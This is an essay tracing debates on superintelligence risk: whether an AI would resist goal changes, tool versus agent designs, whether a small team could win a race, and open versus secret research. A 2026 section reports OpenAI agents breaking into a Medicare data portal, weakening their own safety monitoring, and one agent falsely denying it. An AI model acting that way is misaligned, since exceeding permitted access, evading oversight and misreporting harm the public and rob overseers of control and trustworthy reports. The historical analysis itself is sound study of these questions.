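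*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses whether a superintelligence would resist a change to its goals. Muehlhauser relied on a paper in which Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and that some intermediate aims are useful for a "wide range" of final goals. Muehlhauser counted protecting the final goal among these aims. Goertzel replied that a "wide range" does not mean nearly all, so Bostrom had not shown that the AIs people were likely to build would have such aims. He expected a superintelligence with a foolish goal, such as calculating pi, to adopt a less foolish one as it interacted with the world. Muehlhauser couldn't see why it would consider its own goal foolish.

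Goertzel may have been right that goals drift, but drift wouldn't let people correct a machine, because a machine that changes its goals for its own reasons can change them for the worse. He offered some hope that a mistake would correct itself, but he gave people no way to fix it if it didn't.

He ended by saying that both sides' intuitions were stronger than their arguments. He felt sure that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could only argue that it might. He also observed that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is about right as a description of politics. But the low bar for starting makes sense when people can abandon a project that goes badly, and the two sides disagreed about whether that would be possible with a superintelligence.

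### A theory that nobody has tested

Karnofsky (2012) used the one-chance argument against the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, that it had a formal argument that the AI's goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and suitably experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on.

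He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and this plan would have none until it was too late. He quoted Dai's comparison with cryptography, where even after decades of practice, people still found mistakes in proofs that a system was secure, or in the definition of security. A proof of Friendliness would probably be harder, and there wouldn't be decades to improve the methods.

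Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. The programmers might specify exactly the values they had in mind, and those values might prove disastrous in a way they had not foreseen. Or the goal might be sound but the AI's picture of the world wrong, and the error might not show until the AI had already changed a great deal. By the institute's own account, one small mistake of any of these kinds could lead to disaster.

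If he was right, a small group with an untested theory shouldn't launch a superintelligence, however careful its members are, because care can improve a theory but can't replace an experiment.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and suggested further ways it could fail. Even the best researchers might not be clever enough, or no one might be unselfish enough to build a Friendly AI when they could build one that made them king. But he thought that not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI, so trying gave people at least some chance. This argument holds only if someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway. If people can prevent that, a 90 per cent chance of disaster is a strong reason to do so.

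Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know that 100 such experts would miss something. He wrote that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so what people want must be complicated but not endless. He also thought that critics misunderstood the purpose of proving that an AI will keep its goals while it rewrites itself. In his view, such a proof gives the design a chance of working but doesn't make the AI safe, because the programmers still have to choose the right goals. He thought most goals that look good at first would lead to everyone's death even if the AI kept to them perfectly.

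One reader replied that hackers had recently broken into the web browser Google Chrome by combining fourteen separate bugs, and Chrome doesn't rewrite itself. Chrome is also finite, and competent teams had been checking it for years. Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky couldn't justify his number, but the number hardly matters, because a team with only one attempt would need good evidence that it had missed nothing. Neither man could say how to get that evidence without experiments.

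### A machine that only gives advice

Karnofsky believed that there was a safe way to experiment. He had worked it out in a 2011 email exchange with Tallinn, where he called it a "Google Maps AGI" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Similarly, Karnofsky's AGI would work out what the user wanted, predict the result of each possible action, score the results and report the best action, but it would contain no code for carrying that action out.

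By 2012 he was calling this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which acts on its own conclusions. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on the difference. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he described how careful people might use a tool. They would ask it for a plan, question it about the consequences and adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many rounds had gone well. A mistake at any stage would produce a bad plan, which they could decline to follow.

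Tallinn thought any hard takeoff would be dangerous because it would leave people no time to correct or reverse it. He put the chance of one this century in double digits. He also thought it was too easy to turn a tool into an agent, since this would only take a short master program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best next step and carried it out. He imagined one that kept querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. A developer could also ask the tool how to improve its own code and install whatever it suggested. Groups with competing tools would be under pressure not to leave theirs idle while a human considered the answer.

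Karnofsky agreed that the master program would probably be easy to write, but he doubted that developers would use it. He wrote that nearly all software only advised people until they connected it to something that acts, which they didn't do "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". He expected AGI to follow the same pattern.

Tallinn argued that for this forecast to hold, the first AGI would have to be a tool that worked without side effects and that nobody could use to make another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all this at less than 10 per cent based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1 per cent after allowing for other evidence. Karnofsky thought that if AGI arrived suddenly, a tool was overwhelmingly likely to come first. But he thought it more likely that people working with narrower AI programs would make the institute's research obsolete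 before AGI arrived.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the phone call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei wondered whether there was a bomb and, if there was, whether the steps people thought would defuse it were the ones most likely to set it off.

Karnofsky wrote that a tool would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people, but not with every owner. An owner could ask it how to make superweapons, and Karnofsky thought the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win control of the world. His proposal was therefore a possible way to correct mistakes in the machine, but it would not stop an owner from misusing it.

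Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the phrase "Just make suggestions" didn't specify a design. He argued that a real planner can't examine every possible action, so it has to invent promising ones, and that doing this well takes more than faster human thinking. With the Rubik's Cube, for example, researchers spent fifteen years proving that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen finding a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They had to write new software because no human brain can find such solutions unaided. In his view, a tool that plans better than all of humanity would have to write software too.

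He also doubted that people could check the answers. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Telling the tool to give accurate and understandable answers causes other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

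Karnofsky suggested starting from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner, and printing out its plans for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs. Its programmers would not know how it represented the world, so they could not read its plans or give it a goal that referred to anything outside its sensors.

These are good reasons to expect human reviewers to miss some errors, but not to expect them to miss every one. A machine that stops after each answer also gives people more chances to catch errors than one that doesn't. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best design. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely the benefit of having a human approve an AI's suggestions, which was central to Karnofsky's proposal.

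Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what developers would do. Yudkowsky argued that programmers put a human in the loop mainly when the machine can't yet manage alone. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds, all without human approval. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Karnofsky's on this point, since AI companies later built agents.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

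Yudkowsky restated the one-chance claim in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They divide history into the time before an AI can overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that engineers must learn everything they need in the time before, and that what they learn must then work on the first attempt, in conditions they could never test. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can examine as much as they like on the ground but can't reach after launch.

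They no longer think a careful team should go ahead. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, including people who share their views. This position fits the one-chance argument better than the institute's old plan did, because it applies the same caution to every launch.

Several reviewers criticized the book's assumption of a sudden change. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the book depends on a very rapid rise in AI ability but does little to defend that assumption. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar complaint. If AI improves in small steps, each system is only a little stronger than one people have already studied, and they can use older systems to help test and monitor the new one. This is Goertzel's plan with better tools. It makes a fatal surprise less likely but doesn't rule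 it out, because one of those small steps would still produce the first system people couldn't stop.

By 2026, weaker AI systems had gone wrong many times. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence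 but that it had no satisfying explanation.

People could respond to all of these errors. OpenAI found out what its agents had done, remained able to stop or change them, and published accounts that other developers could learn from. To that extent, Goertzel and Karnofsky were right that people would learn things from early systems that they had not learned from theory. But Karnofsky had also predicted that developers would not let software act until they were very confident it was safe, and these incidents are evidence against that prediction.

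These cases don't settle what would happen with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's claim that a mistake would be permanent applied only to an AI that could defeat the people trying to correct it, and none of these agents could. OpenAI's corrections depended on somebody noticing the problem and on the agent being unable to prevent the repair. The monitoring cases are the most relevant to his argument because those agents interfered with the monitoring people used to notice problems, though apparently not to protect any goal of their own. If developers can't stop such behaviour in agents they still control, they have little reason to expect success with stronger ones. Stopping it would teach them something useful, but not whether the same methods work on a system that can resist them.

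## Could a small team get there before everyone else?

A careful team protects nobody if a careless one launches first. So anyone who concluded from the one-chance argument that a few trustworthy people should build the machine had to believe those people could finish before Google, the Pentagon and every university.

Small groups rarely get far ahead of everyone else. A firm with a better battery still buys its steel, software and electricity from the same suppliers as its rivals, and the rivals copy the battery within a few years. Yudkowsky thought AI might be an exception. If building a mind depends mostly on a few deep ideas, ten people might find them as easily as ten thousand. And once a machine can do research, the team can use it instead of hiring more people.

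### UberTool and Engelbart

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with Hanson's story about a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool Corp. The company has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another, much as faster chips run better chip-design software, which helps design faster chips. It plans to spend millions improving the tools in this way. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries.

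Hanson wrote that even a tiny chance of such a prize might justify an investment, but he asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that high. Tools often improve one another, but the resulting burst of progress usually runs out quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. Hanson's list also included farming, which Yudkowsky thought set too low a standard.

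The next day Hanson offered a real case, that of the American computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the potential of computers, the most powerful invention of his century, years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on its own tools. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given that team of taking over the world, though Engelbart had never suggested that it might.

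Two days later, in "Friendly Teams", Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that the team had lacked some key idea, and thought that visiting the future to see modern software wouldn't have helped it much. He argued that besides key ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of toolmakers and users. He knew of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but none that had done so by improving their own tools. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to be different.

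One failure can't show that it's impossible for a small team to get there first. Engelbart's tools also differed importantly from a seed AI, because they only helped people think, and a person still had to come up with each new idea.

Hanson then listed conditions that put one competitor far ahead of the others. A lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning one round helps a firm win the next. It tends to be small when information leaks, firms share standards, and firms need one another's products. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had spread more evenly than life, since one form of life seems to have wiped out every other. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and he didn't see why an AI would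 build on its own successes any better than a team of people with good tools.

### How growth could stay inside one project

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure with some arithmetic. Suppose a team creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. Making its own people 50 per cent more productive would then raise its overall progress by half a per cent, too little to notice.

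He borrowed a quantity called *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the number of further fissions each fission sets off. Here it is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never passes two. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If *k* stays above 1, growth doesn't stop. Engelbart bought his chips and electricity, so he couldn't use his better software to make either cheaper. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have got *k* above 1 even if he had made both himself.

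An AI project could do much more of the work itself. If the AI does the research, each improvement makes it better at improving itself, without relying on outside suppliers. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about uploads, human minds copied onto computers, although he said he didn't really believe the story. Several countries race to produce uploads, and one gets working copies a day before the others. On very advanced hardware the copies think ten thousand times faster than people, so in an hour they do about a year's research, which they use to make themselves ten times faster. In the second hour they speed up tenfold again, to a million times human speed. At that speed, the remaining 22 hours of the country's lead give them about 2,500 years to work.

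The leading country could publish its methods and let everyone catch up, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run uploads even faster.

Yudkowsky also expected improvements to an AI to be hard to share. He pointed out that the AI programs of 2008 exchanged very little of what they had learned, because their designs differed so much. Human brains could not install the improvements at all. He wrote that in a world of self-improving machines, people would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology.

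Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method as much as to his conclusion. He argued that people know little about the distant future, so they should rely on ideas that specialists have already tested on familiar cases. Economists had spent decades testing theories of growth, whereas Yudkowsky wanted readers to trust theories he had made up himself.

Yudkowsky replied that many theories fit the same history. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It had held while the engineers' brains stayed the same, so the record can't show what would happen if the engineers themselves ran on the latest chip. Hanson cited his own paper, which used a standard growth model to study machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and complained that its machines got cheaper but never thought faster than people. Hanson answered that economists normally combine the number of workers,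 their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake, because a hundred people working for a year can't replace one person working for a hundred years.

He was right that some work has to be done in sequence. This makes speed valuable, but it doesn't show that the fastest team will keep its results to itself.

### What each of them should expect to see

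If Hanson was right, we should expect progress to come from many places, developers to copy one another and trade parts, the leader to stay only a little ahead, and the wider economy to speed up before any one project can dominate it.

Yudkowsky's view implies that different AI systems would share little with each other and that the important advances would come from people with better ideas, who might be few and have little money. Once a system became good enough at AI research, its owner's lead would grow, perhaps too quickly for outsiders to react.

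These forecasts are hard to compare fairly because Yudkowsky's has two stages. Years of gradual, widely shared progress would be evidence against his view of how people would build the first capable system, but much weaker evidence against his view of what happens next, since he expected the sudden growth to begin only when AI could do the research.

### The recruiting standard

If progress depends more on a few deep ideas than on labour, choosing the right people is very important. In about 2003 Yudkowsky wrote a web page describing the people he wanted, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", which *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes in part. Programmers who weren't geniuses could compete for a limited number of places, to work on tasks that could be separated from the deep problems. He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful", but he wouldn't hold "reckless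 youth" against anyone. He admitted that he had written much of the page to scare people away, and that those he eventually hired wouldn't have needed to read it all.

He also wrote that the team would probably work in Java, an ordinary business programming language. Some LessWrong readers later found this funny because the same document doubted whether the best programmers on the planet would be good enough. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a fast, well-tested language that was not C++.

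The institute later learned that the page had scared away more than one brilliant candidate, who never got in touch for fear of not being good enough. Yudkowsky said the page's standard applied only to "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World" and not to every job at the institute. *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, whose author had at first taken the page for a parody, reports that a machine-learning researcher said in 2017 that a crank had clearly written it. When asked about the page that year, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper that he would now write differently but wouldn't retract.

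One LessWrong reader asked why the institute didn't recruit from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. "Not nearly high-end enough," Yudkowsky replied. He wanted medallists from the international mathematics and programming olympiads, because nobody yet had the professional skills he needed and he had to look for raw talent. A former olympiad competitor answered that solving small problems is a different skill from choosing a line of research, and that Google was trying to attract the same people with far more money. Another reader, who expected to be downvoted for saying so, guessed that Google was more likely than the institute to build an AGI first.

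In 2012 *Building toward a Friendly AI team* set out the institute's requirements again. Members would need the mathematical ability of an olympiad medallist. They would also have to be altruistic, unusually rational, and so committed that no hedge fund could hire them away, since they would take dangerous knowledge with them. The number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0", so the institute would have to train its own by finding gifted mathematicians, teaching them about rationality and the risks of AI, and giving the most devoted a three-month trial. One commenter, an olympiad gold medallist, had hardly used mathematics since university.

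The institute had very little money for any of this. According to meeting notes published by GiveWell (2011), its four full-time employees earned a total of about $226,000 a year, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky.

### The Manhattan Project and the lone genius

In the LessWrong thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, Shulman named recruiting and secrecy as the institute's big problems. He was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, it could gather a competent team, including people whose results in mathematics contests put them in the top one in 100,000. He was less confident that the team would include a large share of the talent working on AGI.

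He compared it with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, which employed 21 past or future Nobel Prize winners. (Business Insider's *31 Nobel Prize winners had ties to the Manhattan Project* (2024) has a higher count because it includes looser connections.) AI was attracting a much smaller share of the world's scientists than the bomb had, so a small team could more easily stand out. But the same reasoning implies that the team would lose this advantage as soon as other people began to take AGI seriously, which the institute was working hard to persuade them to do.

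The comparison is also awkward because the laureates were a tiny part of a workforce of more than 100,000, as *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* pointed out in 2013. Its author, a MIRI donor, couldn't understand why Yudkowsky thought such a small organisation might beat Google or the US Department of Defense.

The post quotes Yudkowsky's explanation from a live debate with Hanson in 2011. People know why it's hard to build a star, he said, because they know how much hydrogen they would have to collect. But nobody knew why it was hard to build a mind, so the task might be fairly easy for someone who was no longer confused about it. He wasn't very afraid of governments, because he didn't think anyone could solve the problem by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it. He thought it needed very bright researchers and a sponsor who didn't demand a progress report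 every two years.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued more broadly that an extra decade helps science much more than extra scientists do. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Perhaps discoveries have to come in a certain order, or a field has to wait for its older generation to die.

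The 2013 post agreed that doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time needed to solve a problem, but attributed this mainly to the remaining problems being harder. Chip makers, for example, needed more and more researchers just to keep up their usual pace. It argued that people overlook this because of "lone genius bias", a habit of crediting one person with the work of many. Some people even think Einstein invented the atomic bomb. Single-author papers had almost disappeared from science, and the Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists, although a great many experimenters had helped to find the particle.

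One commenter replied that progress in mathematics seems to depend much more on lone geniuses. The objection was reasonable, because MIRI thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was mathematical. But a small group might produce a mathematical theory of safe goals without being able to afford to build a working machine.

Muehlhauser largely agreed with the post. He doubted MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself, though he thought it might have to try if AGI arrived surprisingly soon and nobody larger took safety seriously. In another reply, apparently also his, he suspected that the easiest way to AGI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", producing a "Kludge AI", a clumsy collection of parts that stumbled into improving itself. He reasoned that evolution had produced human intelligence without philosophical insight, so Google or China might do the same with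 the computers and researchers available in 35 years. He hoped MIRI and its friends could still get there first by recruiting people good at both philosophy and mathematics, since hardly anyone else was looking for them.

### Safety work and speed

A careful team has more to do than its rivals. Like them, it has to build a machine that works, but it also needs a sound theory of what goals the machine will have. It has to discard any promising design that it can't show to be safe, and Shulman said that the ability to stop in this way was one of the main reasons for wanting a small team. If the careless teams need 20 years and the safety work adds 10 more, a careful team working at the same speed needs 30. To finish at the same time as the others, it must start ten years earlier or work one and a half times as fast.

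Yudkowsky did not expect careful researchers to build the first self-improving AI by default. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that, unless something changed, it would come from "researchers with shallow insights".

When a LessWrong reader raised this difficulty with the institute, another reader suggested that people who understand a problem finish before those who try whatever seems promising. If so, care might save time. The first reader replied that sensible rivals would also try to understand the problem, and would fill the gaps with guesses. This seems right, and a careful team can't fill its own gaps that way.

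Someone else proposed doing the really hard work before anyone had a reason to compete. The reply was, "That would be nice, but there is no reason to think it is happening." At the time, Yudkowsky was mostly writing about rationality, and he expected to need at least a year of mathematical study before he could return to the theory of self-modifying AI.

### Would a government let them finish?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quoted the institute's claim that the most advanced projects would have the "brightest AI researchers", who would therefore be the most likely to make their machines friendly. He replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

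In 2004, Yudkowsky published a plan for an AI that would work out what humanity really wanted. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found it hard to imagine the Singularity Institute (SIAI) beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he wrote, the US government would "simply take over their project" and threaten the institute's members with prison if they continued the work or publicised it.

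Hibbard had a precedent from his own state. In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. By Hibbard's account, the government took over the work and threatened Davida in the same way, because the device might have made it harder to read other countries' secret messages. Hibbard expected the Defense Department, which was investing heavily in AI, to see the national security implications of an AGI in private hands just as clearly. He thought it might first invite the team to cooperate, if its members could get security clearances.

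Hibbard admitted that the government had since largely given up trying to suppress cryptography research. A government can silence one inventor more easily than a whole field, so the precedent is a greater threat to a small closed team than to open research.

But Davida drew attention by applying for a patent, which a secret team needn't do. Yudkowsky had planned to run his final program quietly on rented machines. If the program then improved itself within a week, officials would have little time to find it and even less to understand it. Hibbard's argument is much stronger if progress takes years, because a government could then see a team pulling ahead.

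Hibbard also noticed that the 2004 plan gave the AI no way to deal with competitors. If the AI couldn't work out what humanity wanted, it was supposed to stop without creating any superintelligent minds. Somebody else could then create them by another method, and he thought voters would be too fond of AI's benefits to ban it.

### The race in 2026

None of the leading AI developers is a small team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have thousands of people working on AI, and they spend far more on computing than the institute could ever have raised. The leading labs built their systems by training very large programs on enormous amounts of data, and Yudkowsky was wrong to think that computing power would matter so little. The reply about Kludge AI was a much better forecast, although its author thought success might take another 35 years.

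Small groups still had some of the important ideas. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They published it, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Yudkowsky was partly right. A few people can find a crucial idea, but this one gave its discoverers no lasting lead.

Leads are generally short. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest public models from American labs. The real gap is larger, because the leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. Developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and can train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to share very little, so Hanson's emphasis on leaks looks better here. But a few very large companies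 lead, so the field is much more concentrated than an economy full of specialised toolmakers.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, though people and machines still do much of this work together. Karnofsky expected this kind of collaboration in his 2011 conversation with Tallinn, published by GiveWell. He thought teams of people and computers would surpass unaided people in every field, including the study of intelligence, before computers did so alone.

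This brings the labs closer to the conditions Yudkowsky described, since they can use each new model to help build the next. They still don't fully meet those conditions, because most of them buy chips and electricity from other companies, and faster programming doesn't speed up everything else, a problem Engelbart's team might have recognised. A lab whose machines also chose and ran the experiments might gain much more.

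Nobody knows yet whether Hibbard was right about a government takeover, because no small group has come close to building a superintelligence.

The main question between Hanson and Yudkowsky is also still open. Rivals can catch up with a lab that is a few months ahead partly because people still do much of the research, and people everywhere work at about the same speed. If a lab's machines could do all the research, a few months' lead might equal decades of human work. Hanson's evidence from farming, industry and Engelbart's laboratory comes from times when no tool could do that.

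## Would publishing the research make the outcome safer?

A project that publishes its methods gives rivals part of its lead, so anyone who wants a careful team to finish first has a reason not to publish. Hibbard cared more about whom the machine would serve than about who finished first. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, he argued that the design of any superhuman AI should be open source.

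### Hibbard's case for open designs

Hibbard expected that once machines could do every job better than people, they would put everyone out of work and make their owners rich. People with money would buy extensions for their own brains. Everyone else would eventually be unable to follow discussions among the most intelligent people and machines, and so would have no real part in politics. He thought people should worry as much about a small group using AI to rule everyone else as about AI turning against humanity, the usual threat in films.

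Hibbard compared AI designers to elected officials and company directors, who act for other people and are sometimes tempted to act for themselves. The usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. He argued that AI designers, and the executives and officials who pay for their work, act for all of humanity whether they like it or not. This role had no basis in law, and they might not feel that they owed the public anything. Hibbard wanted the law and the public to treat them as humanity's agents and to make them publish their designs.

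A published design would give the public only some of this protection. People would also need to know that the design matched the program running on the company's machines. Somebody would have to work out from the code whose interests the program favoured, and people would then need the power to act on that finding.

Hibbard also expected outside readers to find errors that the designers had missed, including errors in any proof that an AI would stay friendly. He doubted that such a proof was possible. Legg had argued on his blog in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard replied that a machine has to act on its intentions in the physical world, so Legg's argument applied to them too. That doesn't quite follow, because a program can keep a goal that it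 fails to achieve. Even with a sound proof, someone would have to check that the program met the proof's assumptions, and more people could do that if the code were public.

Hibbard's last argument was about trust. He expected a fierce political fight over AI, and thought that developers who worked openly would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had some part in the decisions. The Singularity Institute's attitude puzzled him. Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion, yet he wanted AI designers to obey strict constraints, which Hibbard thought only governments could enforce. Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react, which was close to what Yudkowsky had planned in 2000. If that was the plan, Hibbard couldn't see why the institute worked so hard to publicise the subject.

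Hibbard offered Vis5D as evidence that openness brings out the best in people. He had released the program, which displays data in three dimensions, as open source in 1989, and none of his fears came true. Users were generous with their help, and the mailing lists had some foolishness but never a flame war. A proprietary system in his own department, by contrast, had caused mistrust and technical trouble. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, and it also concerns a program that nobody could have used to do much harm.

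### His answer on misuse

Open code would also reach malicious and incompetent people. Hibbard answered that good and competent people would have to build AI before they did and use it to stop them. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy because those countries led in science. Democratic governments also controlled the most technological resources, so he thought they would win a race in which everybody had the same designs. He expected a broad public movement to keep those governments honest.

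All this would take time, but he thought there would be plenty. He expected people to live with talking computers and household robots long before any machine matched a human. After that, a machine might need years or decades to learn from the world before its intelligence exploded. If he was wrong and there was a hard takeoff, the answer would fail, because the first group to get the public code working would win before any government noticed.

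Hibbard accepted that humanity had arguably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but he thought AI was different. Those weapons can only kill and destroy, and the elites who control them have good reason not to use them, since they would damage their own economies and lose legitimacy. An elite with a superintelligence would become more powerful by using it selfishly, and could use it to stop anyone else from building one. This is a strong argument against trusting a secret team, but it is also an argument against giving everyone the design, because a malicious group that finished first would have the same advantages.

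### OpenCog and the risk of copying

Goertzel's OpenCog was the most prominent attempt to build AGI in the open. By 2012 its developers were working on game characters, robots and conversation in ordinary language. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) used OpenCog as their main example when comparing open and closed development.

They used "closed approach" to mean a top-secret installation staffed by people chosen for their brilliance and perhaps their moral uprightness. An open approach would work like Linux. They preferred the open approach but said this was an intuition they could not argue for rigorously.

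Their intuition came partly from distrust of any elite that appoints itself to decide what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also doubted that such an elite could keep its secret. Somebody might subvert the leaders, an outside power might seize the project by force, or a member might defect for money or after a quarrel. They thought no group should be confident that it was immune. This is a serious problem for a closed team, which gives up the benefits of publication for secrecy that one unhappy employee can end.

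They took seriously the danger that terrorists would copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. But they pointed out that much dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made very little use of it. They argued that this was because the people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into working machines. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this offered.

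The difficulty of the engineering probably protects people less against misuse of open code than against misuse of open knowledge. A reader of a physics textbook still has to do all the engineering, while someone who copies a working program starts with most of it done. The institute also worried at least as much about careless builders as about malicious ones. Skilled engineers can be careless, and they could easily use OpenCog's code.

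Most of the nine methods in the title would be hard to enforce on such people. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to teach an AGI ethics in stages, the way people teach children. They wanted its first attempts at improving itself to go slowly, with people closely involved. They also hoped to give it a blend of many people's values, provided each side agreed it included enough of its own view. OpenCog's managers could do all this with their own copy, but they couldn't stop a stranger from taking the code and leaving those steps out.

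The ninth method in Goertzel and Pitt's "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012) was to build AGI soon, before enough technology was available for people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead by brute force. Open-source AGI code is part of that technology, so their own project, OpenCog, would have helped such people catch up.

They also had little faith in government control. They thought nobody would agree to a ban before an "AGI Sputnik" moment convinced everyone that AGI was close, partly because nobody could say where ordinary software ended and early AGI began. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on tests for it. After that moment, a ban would fail because AGI's benefits would be too obvious and any country that stopped would expect the others to continue. They feared that a widely broken ban would be worse than none, because the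 work would move to places less concerned with safety. If they were right, governments could still enter the race, as Hibbard hoped, but couldn't keep others out.

Goertzel and Pitt concluded that neither approach was a panacea.

### The case for holding results back

The institute had helped fund OpenCog, but it was much more cautious with its own mathematics. In early 2013 a member of its staff, apparently Muehlhauser, told LessWrong readers that the institute decided case by case what to keep secret and would discuss low-risk questions in public. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one result. He didn't expect the institute's own AGI design to be ahead of other people's, so he wanted it to befriend the leading AGI researchers and share its safety work with them, while watching for results that would do harm if they spread. He thought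 Yudkowsky might disagree about how much to share.

Yudkowsky was willing to publish at least the problems. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on Facebook.

To decide case by case, people have to be able to tell which results are dangerous. On LessWrong in 2012, Dai had questioned whether they could, after someone suggested that researchers could stick to relatively safe problems, such as how to work out what humanity wants. He replied that it was hard to know in advance whether a problem was safe, and hard to stop once the research had momentum. He had begun to worry that decision theory, his own subject, was dangerous, and was having trouble getting even himself to stop.

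Decision theory is the study of how an ideal reasoner should choose what to do. A good theory would help somebody build a Friendly AI, but it might be just as useful for building an AI with any other goal. Dai also thought the safe problems were connected to the unsafe ones. To work out what humanity wants, a researcher has to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to the question of how to reason about mathematical facts that one hasn't yet proved. Even if the first researchers were discreet, their papers would attract others, who might publish dangerous results to make their names.

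Muehlhauser answered that he and Yudkowsky agreed with all this, and that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small team working in secret. This left Dai more confused, because the institute was already encouraging its research associates to publish. He asked why, if the institute had known about these dangers, nobody had mentioned them when people were discussing whether to publish papers on his version of decision theory.

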